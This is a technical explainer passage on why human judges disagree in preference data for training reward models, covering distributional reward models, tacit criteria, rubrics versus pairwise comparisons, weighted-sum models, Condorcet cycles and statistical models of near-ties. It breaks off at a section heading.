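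On MultiPref, training on every verdict instead of the majority vote made the Bradley-Terry model less confident everywhere, but no better at picking out the pairs that divide people. Its average confidence fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties. Part of the difficulty is that the model gives each answer a single reward, so a small gap between two rewards can mean either that all judges find the answers about equally good or that half strongly prefer one and half the other.

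The researchers instead predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. One version outputs the mean reward, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which represents how widely judges differ.

The difference between two answers' rewards varies as in Thurstone's law, except that a neural network predicts the standard deviations from the text. During training, a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The network learns to predict the proportion of judges who gave each label. Two answers are likely to divide judges if their mean rewards are close and their standard deviations are large.

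A second version, for HelpSteer2 only, predicts the share of judges who will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It flags an answer as divisive when both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. For single-reward models, the researchers treated a small gap between the two rewards as the sign of a divisive pair.

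| Dataset | Bradley-Terry, majority votes | Best distributional model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.458 | 0.615 | 0.157 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.482 | 0.648 | 0.166 |

The researchers report the gain as 0.16, but it starts from slightly below chance, and even the best model puts the two pairs in the wrong order about 35% of the time. Predicting the spread does not necessarily make a model worse at predicting which answer judges prefer. On MultiPref, the version with a mean and standard deviation was right 66.4% of the time, against 66.3% for Bradley-Terry.

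Even a weak detector can help find the worst cases. The researchers used theirs to rank the prompts in WildBench, a test in which a language model judges other models' answers, and then read the 50 it ranked most divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. Six others were ambiguous prompts where one system asked for clarification, and that reply lost in five cases. Such a test penalises developers for a policy that many people would consider reasonable.

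### How much of a preference can be put into words

Developers could try to remove this source of noise by telling judges exactly what to look for, but this can work only to the extent that people can say what makes one text better than another. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a shared preference people can put into words. They use "tacit" for the part that people struggle to explain.

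The researchers did not ask anyone to compare texts. They collected 317 million existing judgements of 2.8 million texts, including paper acceptances, prizes and upvotes, and arranged them into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, from mathematics to humour. They then compared three ways of predicting which texts people had favoured:

- The verifiable model uses only checks that a program can run, such as whether a software patch passes its tests.
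- The articulated model adds criteria written in words, such as whether every step of a proof is justified. A language model applies them to each text.
- The full model learns directly from the texts and the outcomes, so it can pick up patterns that nobody has described.

AUROC is here the chance that a model ranks a favoured text above one that people passed over. Since guessing gives 0.5, the share of the preference that the written criteria capture is

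(articulated AUROC − 0.5) / (full AUROC − 0.5)

For upvotes on Reddit stories, this is 0.165/0.292, or 57%. The same calculation gives the last column of the table for a selection of tasks:

| What people decided | Articulated model | Full model | Share captured by criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for stories on Reddit | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of academic papers | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
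| Votes for answers on a mathematics forum | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Upvotes for jokes on Reddit | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Accepted answers on a programming forum | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Placement of news stories on a homepage | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |

Written criteria captured most of the preference for jokes, although the researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Community votes were generally harder to explain than selections by editors or prize juries. The unexplained share also tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision, with a moderate correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks.

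These shares depend on having found nearly all the useful criteria. The researchers had several algorithms propose criteria in repeated rounds, then estimated the value of those still missing with a method biologists use to count unseen species. If the latest round raised the AUROC by G, and a fraction μ of its proposals were new, the missing criteria should add at most G × μ/(1 − μ). For example, if the gain was 0.01 and 60% of the proposals were new, the limit would be 0.015. This assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. For Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.665. The estimated maximum with the missing criteria included was 0.668, well below the full model's 0.792.

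Part of the full model's lead might also come from irrelevant patterns, such as the time of day a story was posted. To check this on 13 tasks, the researchers removed from the full model's score everything linearly predictable from a long list of suspect features. In ten of the tasks, the full model then did no better than the written criteria. They consider this correction too severe to count against their result, because some suspect features overlap with real quality (a longer story may also be a better one). Stories and citations were among the three tasks where the full model stayed ahead, so the evidence for a tacit component is much stronger there than elsewhere.

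Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge that people actually hold. Their outcomes are also imperfect measures of preference. Citation counts, for example, reflect attention as well as quality. The method covers only shared preferences and treats personal taste as noise, so criteria that capture 85% of the shared preference for jokes may still explain little about why two readers disagree about a joke.

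Even so, the gap affects which texts rank highest. When the articulated and full models chose different papers from the same group, the full model chose the one with the best citation record 4.4 times as often as the articulated model did. For stories, the ratio was 1.5 to 1.

### Whether a rubric helps

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points for each. In the tax example, if a clear instruction to count mistakes and ignore omissions led 95% of judges to apply the developers' meaning, A's share would rise from 42% to 86%. But if the developers also cared about completeness and forgot to say so, the score would leave it out, even though the judges would agree with one another just as well.

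Spangher and colleagues took their rubrics from automatic searches and published guidance, and a specialist might have written better ones. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics that legal experts had written for 30 realistic tasks, such as drafting a reply brief or analysing a contract. They recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Each lawyer alternated between scoring three documents against the rubric in one task and comparing three documents in pairs in the next.

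To test the methods, the researchers needed documents whose order of quality did not depend on either method. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write each document at an excellent, good or intermediate level. They set the level by instructing the model on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. For each task and level they generated 50 versions, so lawyers rarely saw the same documents. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

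| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level document came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when a method puts the three levels in the intended order and −1 when it reverses them. The researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgements for each task, computed the correlation, and averaged it across tasks. Pooling explains how comparisons that were right only 66.9% of the time could produce a nearly perfect ranking. Each pair of levels in a task was compared about 17 times, and if those comparisons are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time.

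Pooling could not do the same for the rubrics. Yang and colleagues point out that the average rubric score also becomes stable as more lawyers contribute, but it reflects whatever the rubric measures, which may not be the intended differences in quality. About three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties, so documents at different levels usually earned the same points on a criterion.

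The comparisons had a weakness too, because the lawyers may have been judging by length. In 99.3% of the pairs, the higher-level document was longer. The researchers therefore had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the lower-level document with a new version longer than the excellent document. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

A simple model separates the effect of length, L, from the effect of everything else, Q. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, then

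0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

which gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the excellent documents' original advantage over a coin toss. With length balanced, they would win about 57% of the time, which is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics in the main experiment (the two figures come from different sets of pairs). The uncertainty is large, since the 95% interval for the share not associated with length runs from 6% to 57%. Nor is length necessarily a bias. A longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and rewriting a document to a target length may change its quality in other ways.

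The study therefore does not show that comparisons are better in general. It tested one set of rubrics, which the experts had not written to measure the six qualities in the prompts. The comparisons recovered the intended order far better, but it is unclear how much of this was because the lawyers were judging legal quality. They had no stated criteria, and many of them may have judged partly by length.

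A rubric does not always make judges agree. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters of student answers agreed more about overall performance than about the separate criteria. Their agreement reached a tentatively acceptable level on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and only 5 of 31 in economics. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. The inspectors disagreed less when they reviewed one another's work, but adding rules did not reduce the disagreement.

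Part of the reason is that many written criteria still call for taste. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that language models agreed with the majority verdict of human judges 78–84% of the time on whether a research plan addressed its requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on whether its execution was clear. Each judge has to decide what "clear" means, so judges given the same written criterion can still apply different standards.

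Even when a rubric raises agreement among judges, it may not bring them closer to the value that experts have in mind. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) found the criteria on which five language models disagreed most and had another model rewrite those criteria more clearly. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the five rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance. Human judges might respond differently to a clearer rubric.

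Developers can check for this by comparing rubric scores with the overall preferences of people whose judgement they trust. If the two differ, the rubric may be leaving something out, or the overall preferences may depend on something the developers do not want to reward, such as length. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the methods by having judges read the rubric as guidance and then compare the documents as wholes, but their experiment did not test this.

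## What happens when judges weigh the same criteria differently?

Judges can agree on the criteria and on how well each answer meets them, but still prefer different answers because they weigh the criteria differently. Judges 1 and 2 in the earlier example ranked the answers in opposite orders for this reason, and a clearer definition of accuracy would not have changed either ranking.

### The weighted-sum model

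Written for judge k and item x, the weighted sum introduced earlier is

v_k(x) = w_k1 c₁(x) + w_k2 c₂(x) + …

where c₁(x) is the item's score on the first criterion and w_k1 is the weight that judge k gives to that criterion. The weights differ between judges, but the criterion scores do not.

Suppose that there are two criteria, accuracy and brevity, and that each judge's weights add up to 1. Answer x leads answer y by a points on accuracy and trails it by b points on brevity. A judge whose weight for accuracy is w prefers x when wa is greater than (1 − w)b, which is the same as

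w > b/(a + b)

In the earlier example, A led B by 1 point on accuracy and trailed by 2 on brevity, so only judges with an accuracy weight above 2/3 preferred A. Only Judge 1, with a weight of 0.8, did. If one answer is better on both criteria, every judge with positive weights prefers it. Different weights can therefore cause disagreement only when each answer is better on some criterion.

These judges never make mistakes. Economists have a version that adds random error, which they introduced in 1980 and call the mixed or random-coefficient logit model. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, describe a population in which each person chooses according to a logistic formula, as in the Bradley-Terry model, but the weights vary from person to person. For two answers, the chance that a randomly chosen judge prefers x is

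P(x preferred to y) = average over judges of 1 / (1 + e^−(v_k(x) − v_k(y)))

Judge 1 valued A above C by 1.8 points, which gives an 86% chance of choosing A. Judge 2 valued C above A by 1.2 points, which gives a 23% chance of choosing A. A population with equal numbers of each kind of judge would choose A about 54% of the time, which makes the two items look close in value.

McFadden and Train prove that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can come as close as one likes to the choice probabilities of any model in which people choose the option they value most. The theorem does not show which features or how many kinds of judge a good approximation needs. McFadden and Train also warn that the data may not determine the model's parameters.

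### When different weights change the ranking

How much the weights matter depends on the answers as well as the judges. To see why, put all the criteria on the same scale, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the answers. Let S be the matrix of covariances between the criteria, which on this scale are also their correlations. If two judges have weights w and u, their values for the answers have variances w′Sw and u′Su and covariance w′Su. The correlation between the two judges' values is therefore

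w′Su / √((w′Sw)(u′Su))

With two criteria that correlate at ρ, the numerator is

w′Su = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + ρ(w₁u₂ + w₂u₁)

Suppose one judge gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and brevity a weight of 0.2, and another does the reverse. The covariance of their values is 0.32 + 0.68ρ and each variance is 0.68 + 0.32ρ, which gives the correlation r in the middle column of the table. The last column shows how often the judges would prefer different answers in a randomly chosen pair. This rate is arccos(r)/π, assuming the criterion scores are normally distributed.

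| Correlation between accuracy and brevity | Correlation between the judges' values | Pairs on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 19% |
| 0 | 0.47 | 34% |
| −0.6 | −0.18 | 56% |

The weights are the same in every row. Despite their opposite priorities, these judges agree on about four pairs in five when accurate answers also tend to be concise, but they disagree on more than half when accurate answers tend to be longer.

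Smaller differences in weights do less harm. Scores from a judge with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a judge with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would correlate at 0.92 if the criteria were uncorrelated, and still at 0.72 if the criteria correlated at −0.6.

How much the answers differ on each criterion also matters. If all the answers in a batch are about equally accurate, even a judge who cares mostly about accuracy will have to choose by brevity. Two judges may therefore agree on one batch and disagree on the next without either changing their weights.

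### Why equal weights often work well

The same mathematics applies when psychologists predict outcomes such as students' grades from several measurements. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, asked how much accuracy they would lose by giving every measurement the same weight instead of its own best weight. If the measurements are standardised and uncorrelated, replacing a best weight of β with a reduces the share of the outcome's variance that is explained by (β − a)². For example, using 0.8 instead of 0.9 reduces it by only 1 percentage point.

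Suppose the best weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and we use 0.5 for all of them. The expected loss is then 1/48 of the variance, or about 2%, for each measurement. (Wainer gives 1/96 because his integral leaves out the density of the uniform distribution.) With two measurements, the best weights would explain about 54% of the variance on average, and equal weights would explain 50%.

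Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports how well equal weights predicted outcomes in five studies. He and a colleague also tried random weights, drawing 10,000 sets for each study and fixing only whether each measurement raised or lowered the prediction. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the true outcomes.

| What the study predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
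|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, with students at Illinois as judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Grades, with students at Oregon as judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The last column overstates how well the best weights predict, because the researchers fitted them to the same data they tested them on. For the first four studies, Dawes also gives results for fitted weights on new data, and equal weights did better in three of them.

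Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and scoring criteria but bad at combining them. He describes a study in which doctors scored biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease on several features and also rated the disease's overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a weighted sum of the doctors' feature scores did. Judges of chatbot answers may have the same difficulty. If so, some of the apparent differences in their weights would reflect inconsistency rather than settled priorities.

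Equal weights do well because many different sets of weights produce similar rankings. Dawes gives the example of two uncorrelated criteria. If one judge counts the first double and another counts the second double, their values still correlate at 0.80. Adding positively correlated criteria strengthens the effect. Wainer cites a 1938 theorem by Samuel Wilks that nearly any weights give the same predictions if there are enough such criteria. For instance, if every pair of criteria correlates at 0.3, and one judge averages half of the criteria while another averages the other half, the judges' values correlate at 0.68 with ten criteria and at 0.90 with forty.

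Both authors limit the result to criteria that do not conflict. In the earlier table, an equally weighted score would correlate with each judge at 0.96 in the top row, 0.86 in the middle row and 0.64 in the bottom row. Equal weights are a good compromise when the judges nearly agree, but a poor one when accuracy and brevity conflict.

Researchers can check weights used to predict a student's grades against the grades the student later earns, but they have no comparable way to check how much brevity should count against accuracy in a chatbot's answer. The results of Wainer and Dawes can show that the choice of weights makes little difference to a ranking, but they can't show which weights are right when the choice makes a large difference.

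Dawes describes a dispute in which equal weights did help. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to change their ammunition, and policymakers could not agree how to weigh a bullet's ability to stop an attacker against the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Two researchers asked ballistics experts to score the available bullets on these criteria, then weighted the criteria equally. The bullet they found was better than the existing one on all three, and the city council accepted it.

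Only eight of the bullets were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping power and harm and better on one. Dawes points out that any weights would have led to one of these eight. But the choice among the eight depended on the weights, because any bullet on the frontier with better stopping power than another was worse on harm. Similarly, judges who weigh the qualities of chatbot answers differently will mostly agree about which answers are bad, and are more likely to disagree when they compare the best ones.

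### How consistent judges can produce a cycle

When there are three or more criteria, differences in weights can leave a group without any consistent ranking. In another invented example, judges score three new answers from 1 to 3 on accuracy, brevity and tone:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

One judge cares only about accuracy and ranks three answers A, B, C. Another cares only about brevity and ranks them B, C, A. A third cares only about tone and ranks them C, A, B. Nobody makes a mistake or changes their mind.

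A beats B by two votes to one because it is better on accuracy and tone. B beats C by the same margin because it is better on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A because it is better on brevity and tone. Each answer therefore loses to another by a majority vote, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. The criteria conflict here too, since each pair has a correlation of −0.5 across the three answers.

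The Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score, because each gets three of six votes, two against one rival and one against the other.

Equal scores predict that each answer wins half of its comparisons with each rival, but each answer actually beats one rival two-thirds of the time and the other one-third of the time. With only three judges, this difference could easily be chance. If 30 judges compared each pair, ten of each kind, the chi-squared statistic would be 10, far above the earlier threshold of 3.84. No other scores would remove the mismatch, because any ranking of the three answers contradicts at least one majority.

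The check requires judges to compare all three pairs. If developers collect only one pair of answers for each prompt, the data can't show a cycle even if the judges' preferences would produce one.

A cycle of this kind cannot occur with only two criteria. For any two answers, there is then at most one weight on the first criterion at which judges switch from preferring one to preferring the other, so judges who prefer the same answer are all on the same side of that weight. If the number of judges is odd and none is indifferent, the judge with the median weight is always in the majority, so the majority verdicts match that judge's ranking.

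### Do judges really add up weighted scores?

All of this assumes that a judge's overall verdict is a weighted sum. But a judge might refuse to give a high mark to any answer with a serious mistake, however well written it is. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, developed a method that allows for such rules. It uses evaluations in which people give a score for each criterion and an overall score, as conference reviewers and hotel guests often do.

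Their method assumes only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall score if the other criteria stay the same. Functions with this property are called isotonic, and they include weighted sums, thresholds and rules in which one criterion matters only if another is good enough. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the evaluations at random, with three-quarters for fitting and one-quarter for checking.
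2. Fit an isotonic function that stays close to the observed overall scores, with a penalty λ for departing from the nearest weighted sum. A penalty of zero leaves the function free, and an infinite penalty forces it to be a weighted sum.
3. Repeat the fit with different penalties and keep the one that best predicts the evaluations set aside for checking.
4. Fit the function again to all the data with that penalty.

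The result describes how a group of judges combines criteria on average. Differences between judges go into the error term, along with everything else that the criterion scores do not explain.

A weighted sum can misrepresent what judges care about. Suppose a judge gives an answer 1 if it is both accurate and concise and 0 otherwise, so the two criteria matter equally. Among the answers, 100 are both accurate and concise, 200 are only accurate, and 50 are only concise. Linear regression without a constant term gives accuracy a weight of 0.14 and conciseness a weight of 0.57. Conciseness seems four times as important only because there are four times as many answers that are only accurate as answers that are only concise. Kitch and Shah prove that regression can even reverse the order of importance.

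They also prove that for some isotonic functions, even much more flexible versions of the weighted sum do as badly as random guessing "up to a constant factor". This is weaker than it sounds, because the proof only guarantees that the error is at least about 1/18,000 of the largest possible one. It shows that the error does not vanish, but not how large the error is in practice.

In the simulations, the new method did about as well as linear regression when the true rule was a weighted sum. When the overall score depended on the weakest criterion, regression's error was about 1.2 times the new method's with 50 evaluations and more than 13 times with 1,000.

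The difference was smaller in real data. On about 332,000 Tripadvisor hotel reviews from 2019, with six criteria such as service and cleanliness, the new method predicted the overall rating with a mean squared error of 0.217, compared with 0.245 for regression. No isotonic function could have scored below 0.204 on the test data. The new method therefore removed more than two-thirds of the regression error that an isotonic function could remove, but most of the total error remained. A weighted sum may be good enough for predicting a rating, even if it gets the shape of people's preferences wrong. Guests' ratings fell sharply when one aspect of a stay was very bad, while an excellent score on one aspect did little to raise the rating of an otherwise average stay.

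### What conference reviewers care about

Kitch and Shah applied the method to 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 4 on contribution, soundness and presentation, and gave an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

Kitch and Shah found that contribution accounted for 47% of the predictive power of the three criteria, followed by soundness and then presentation. They measured this with Shapley values, which average the improvement in prediction from adding a criterion over every possible order of adding the criteria.

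One more point on a criterion raised the reviewers' overall rating by about 0.4 points if the paper's other scores were 1 or 2, but by about 1.2 points if they were 3 or 4, so the reviewers were not using a simple weighted sum. A penalty of zero performed best, and a pure weighted sum predicted the held-out ratings worse than any other setting.

Kitch and Shah measured how far individual reviewers departed from the common pattern by comparing each overall rating with the fitted function's rating for the same criterion scores. The average difference was 0.9 points, and 1% of reviews differed by more than 3. They also simulated a conference that accepted the 29% of papers with the highest average ratings. Replacing the reviewers' ratings with the fitted ones changed the decision on about 16% of papers.

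Different weights don't explain all of this. The fitted ratings can take any value, while reviewers had to choose an even number. If the fitted ratings were spread evenly, rounding them to the nearest even number would by itself produce an average difference of 0.5 points. Reviewers may also have considered something outside the three criteria, as Kitch and Shah acknowledge. Many papers were also so close to the cutoff that small changes mattered. In the same simulation, moving one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by a single step would have changed the decision on about 30% of submissions.

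An earlier set of reviews gives a further reason for caution. It contains about 27,800 human reviews of papers from ICLR 2024, and similar numbers written by two language models of that year, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70b. For each kind of reviewer, Kitch and Shah measured how much of the variation in overall ratings no isotonic function of the criterion scores could explain. They also measured how far each model's fitted function was from the human one. Taking square roots of their figures gives typical differences in points on the ten-point scale:

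| Reviewer | Unexplained variation | Distance from the human function |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1.1 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 1.1 | 2.3 |

GPT-4o was more consistent than the human reviewers, and its way of combining criteria was closer to theirs than Llama's was. But Llama's ratings varied almost as much as those of thousands of people, even though a single model wrote all its reviews. This much unexplained variation can therefore arise without any differences between judges, so the figure for human reviewers doesn't measure how much people's weights vary.

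### Evidence from people who judge chatbots

The evidence is less direct for chatbot answers. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, studied 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where users choose between answers from two chatbots, keeping creative and everyday requests that did not call for technical accuracy. Two annotators checked 50 of the pairs and found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of them. When both answers are acceptable, a user's choice probably depends more on priorities than on one answer having failed.

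The researchers then had GPT-4o suggest criteria that might lead someone to prefer each answer, and automatically sorted the suggestions into two clusters. If users shared the same criteria, the suggestions for winning answers might have formed one cluster and those for losing answers the other. But the clusters matched the winning and losing answers no better than chance, scoring 0.001 where 1 is a perfect match. For example, some users preferred detailed answers and others short ones.

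This is weak evidence about weights. A language model, not the users, produced the criteria, and the clusters could have formed around something else, such as the topic of the request. A user who favours detail in one request and brevity in another would produce the same pattern without disagreeing with anyone.

Jia and colleagues' other result shows how much rankings can change if people's weights do differ. They trained a reward model that takes a user's stated criteria into account and used it to rank chatbots. When they switched the criterion from long answers to short ones and ranked the chatbots on the same answers, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.83, which means that about nine in ten pairs of chatbots swapped order. Few real users are likely to care so much about length, though.

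Measuring people's weights directly would require many judgements from each person, along with separate scores for every criterion. Dawes suggests that fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations per criterion to predict better than equal weights. With six criteria, each judge would have to give about 100 numerical ratings, or probably make more judgements if they only pick a winner each time.

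## What happens when the difference is too small to judge reliably?

Judges who agree on the criteria and the weights can still choose different answers, because people perceive small differences poorly. In the earlier example, judge 2 valued C above B by only 0.1 and would sometimes pick B by mistake. Psychologists have studied errors like this since the nineteenth century, beginning with judgements of physical weights, lights and sounds.

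### The just-noticeable difference

In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference people notice between two stimuli, which psychologists call the just-noticeable difference, is roughly a constant fraction of the stimulus. If a person can just tell 102 grams from 100, Weber's law predicts that the same person needs 1,020 grams to notice a difference from 1,000.

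Differences do not become noticeable at one exact size, so researchers present pairs of weights many times and plot the proportion of correct choices against the size of the difference. This psychometric curve starts at 50%, where the weights are equal and the judge can only guess, and climbs towards 100%. Researchers often define the just-noticeable difference as the difference at which the curve reaches 75%.

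Gustav Fechner used Weber's law in 1860 to build a scale of sensation, with each just-noticeable difference as one step. If the difference is 2%, doubling a weight takes ln 2/ln 1.02 = 35 steps, whether from 100 grams to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The models for scoring comparisons also imply a just-noticeable difference, taken as the gap at which the higher-valued item is chosen 75% of the time. This gap is ln 3 = 1.10 in Bradley-Terry, or 191 Elo points, and 0.95 dispersions in Thurstone's Case V.

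In the 1880s, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow asked people to compare very similar weights and concluded that no difference was too small to influence the choices. A judge who feels unable to tell two weights apart may still guess correctly more than half the time.

### What carries over to the quality of a text

The general shape of the curve probably carries over, since judges should make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better. Narimanzadeh and colleagues call this a reasonable assumption, based on earlier research into agreement between raters.

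Weber's law is harder to apply to the quality of texts than to weight. Researchers can weigh two objects without asking the judge, but they have to infer the gap in quality between two texts from judges' choices. If 75% of judges choose text A over text B, Bradley-Terry puts A ahead by 1.10 logits, however good or bad the two texts are. A just-noticeable difference defined by that 75% threshold is therefore always the same size on the latent scale, so the scale can't be used to test Weber's law. Researchers could instead test the law on properties they can count, such as factual errors. The difference between zero errors and one may be easier to notice than the difference between ten and eleven.

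Image quality falls between weights and texts. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) uses a Thurstone model in which the share of people who choose the better image depends only on the gap between the two images' latent values. This assumption is plausible for versions of one photograph that differ only in how distorted they are.

It is less plausible for texts that differ in kind. Judge 3 in the earlier example valued A and C equally, although A was accurate but long and C was concise but wrong. That judge can see the differences and still hesitate. If someone corrects a misspelling in A, the judge will pick the corrected version over the original almost every time, but will probably still hesitate between the corrected version and C, choosing each about half the time. The gap in value is equally small in both pairs.

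A large difference can also be hard to see. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) separates comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden. An answer about a tax form might give the wrong deadline in its ninth paragraph, where few judges would check it. The paper uses an attention multiplier β for how much of the true difference Δ affects the choice, and a term η for influences such as the order of the answers. With a logistic curve, the chance of choosing the better answer is

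P = 1 / (1 + e^−(βΔ + η))

A small difference that judges see fully (Δ = 0.3, β = 1, η = 0) gives 57%. So does a difference ten times as large that judges mostly miss (Δ = 3, β = 0.1, η = 0). Two equally good answers also give 57% if judges lean slightly towards whichever comes first (η = 0.3). More judgements of the same kind would measure the 57% more precisely in all three cases but would not uncover the wrong deadline. Judges would need more time or a way to check the facts to find it.

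### Four models of a near-tie

Researchers make different assumptions about how judges behave when two items are close in value. In the formulas below, d is the gap in value between the better and worse items, in Bradley-Terry units, and P is the chance that the judge picks the better one.

In both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, the probability P of choosing the better item rises smoothly with the difference d between the two items' values. Bradley-Terry gives P = 1/(1 + e^−d), and Thurstone with the same spread of errors gives P = Φ(d/1.81), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Even the smallest difference makes the better item more likely to be chosen, so enough judgements will show which item is better.

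**A hard threshold.** Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, argued that people cannot discriminate perfectly between levels of utility, the economists' term for how much someone values a thing. He proposed a kind of ranking called a semiorder, in which a person has no preference between items that are too close. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, gives the rule that Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved equivalent for any finite set of items:

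x is preferred to y exactly when v(x) > v(y) + δ.

The theory contains no probabilities. If a judge with no preference has to choose anyway, the simplest assumption is that they flip a coin, so P is 1/2 when d is at most δ and 1 when d is larger.

**A tie option.** Agresti (1992) describes how Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model in 1967 to allow a verdict of "no preference". Their judge calls a tie whenever the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold η. The better item wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−(d − η)), the worse item wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(d + η)), and the rest are ties. In terms of the items' strengths, with θ = e^η, *3. The Rao-Kupper Model* (2023) gives

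P(tie) = (θ² − 1)πᵢπⱼ / [(πᵢ + θπⱼ)(πⱼ + θπᵢ)]

Davidson proposed a simpler rule in 1970. *Paired comparisons with ties* gives it in the form

P(tie) = ν √(P(i wins) × P(j wins))

where ν sets how common ties are. The better item then wins with probability e^(d/2)/(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν).

**A constant error rate** means that the judge picks the worse item with the same probability ε at every gap, so P = 1 − ε. Christiano and colleagues (2017) added a constant error rate to the smooth curve by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which gives P = 0.05 + 0.9/(1 + e^−d). Half of the random answers are correct by luck, so the error rate falls to 5% for very large gaps, not 10%.

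The table shows each model applied to gaps of 0.2 and 3. Both thresholds are 0.5, and ν is 0.65, which makes ties between equal items as common under Davidson's rule as under Rao and Kupper's.

| Model | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Thurstone | 54.4% | 95.1% |
| Bradley-Terry | 55.0% | 95.3% |
| Hard threshold | 50% | 100% |
| Rao-Kupper (win, tie, loss) | 43%, 24%, 33% | 92%, 5%, 3% |
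| Davidson (win, tie, loss) | 42%, 24%, 34% | 84%, 12%, 4% |
| Constant 5% error | 95% | 95% |
| Bradley-Terry with 10% random answers | 54.5% | 90.7% |

If 10% of answers are random but developers fit a plain Bradley-Terry model, large gaps shrink more than small ones. A gap of 3 appears as 2.28, while a gap of 0.20 appears as 0.18. A single careless click can also change the plain model's scores a lot. At a gap of 10, the worse item has a probability of winning of about 1 in 22,000 under that model, so one such win pulls the two scores sharply together. If the model includes the 10% of random answers, this probability is never below 1 in 20.

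Developers who let judges call ties can discard them and fit Bradley-Terry to the remaining judgements if Davidson's model is correct, because the odds of a win against a loss stay the same. If Rao and Kupper's model is correct, discarding ties exaggerates the gaps between items, so a gap of 0.2 becomes 0.25 and a gap of 3 becomes 3.45. Both models may need adapting to fit well, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found when it applied them to data from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena).

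Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos use a different tie rule in their simulation. Two equal items tie a third of the time, and the chance of a tie falls exponentially with the gap, to 12% at 200 Elo points. They draw the true values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 points. Leaving ties aside, half of all random pairs would be less than one just-noticeable difference apart on the usual Elo curve. However, the formula they print has e where Elo's has 10, which makes the judges much noisier. Under that formula, a 100-point lead would give the better item a 56% chance of winning instead of the 64% they quote, and about 88% of random pairs would be less than one just-noticeable difference apart.

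### Which errors do the most damage

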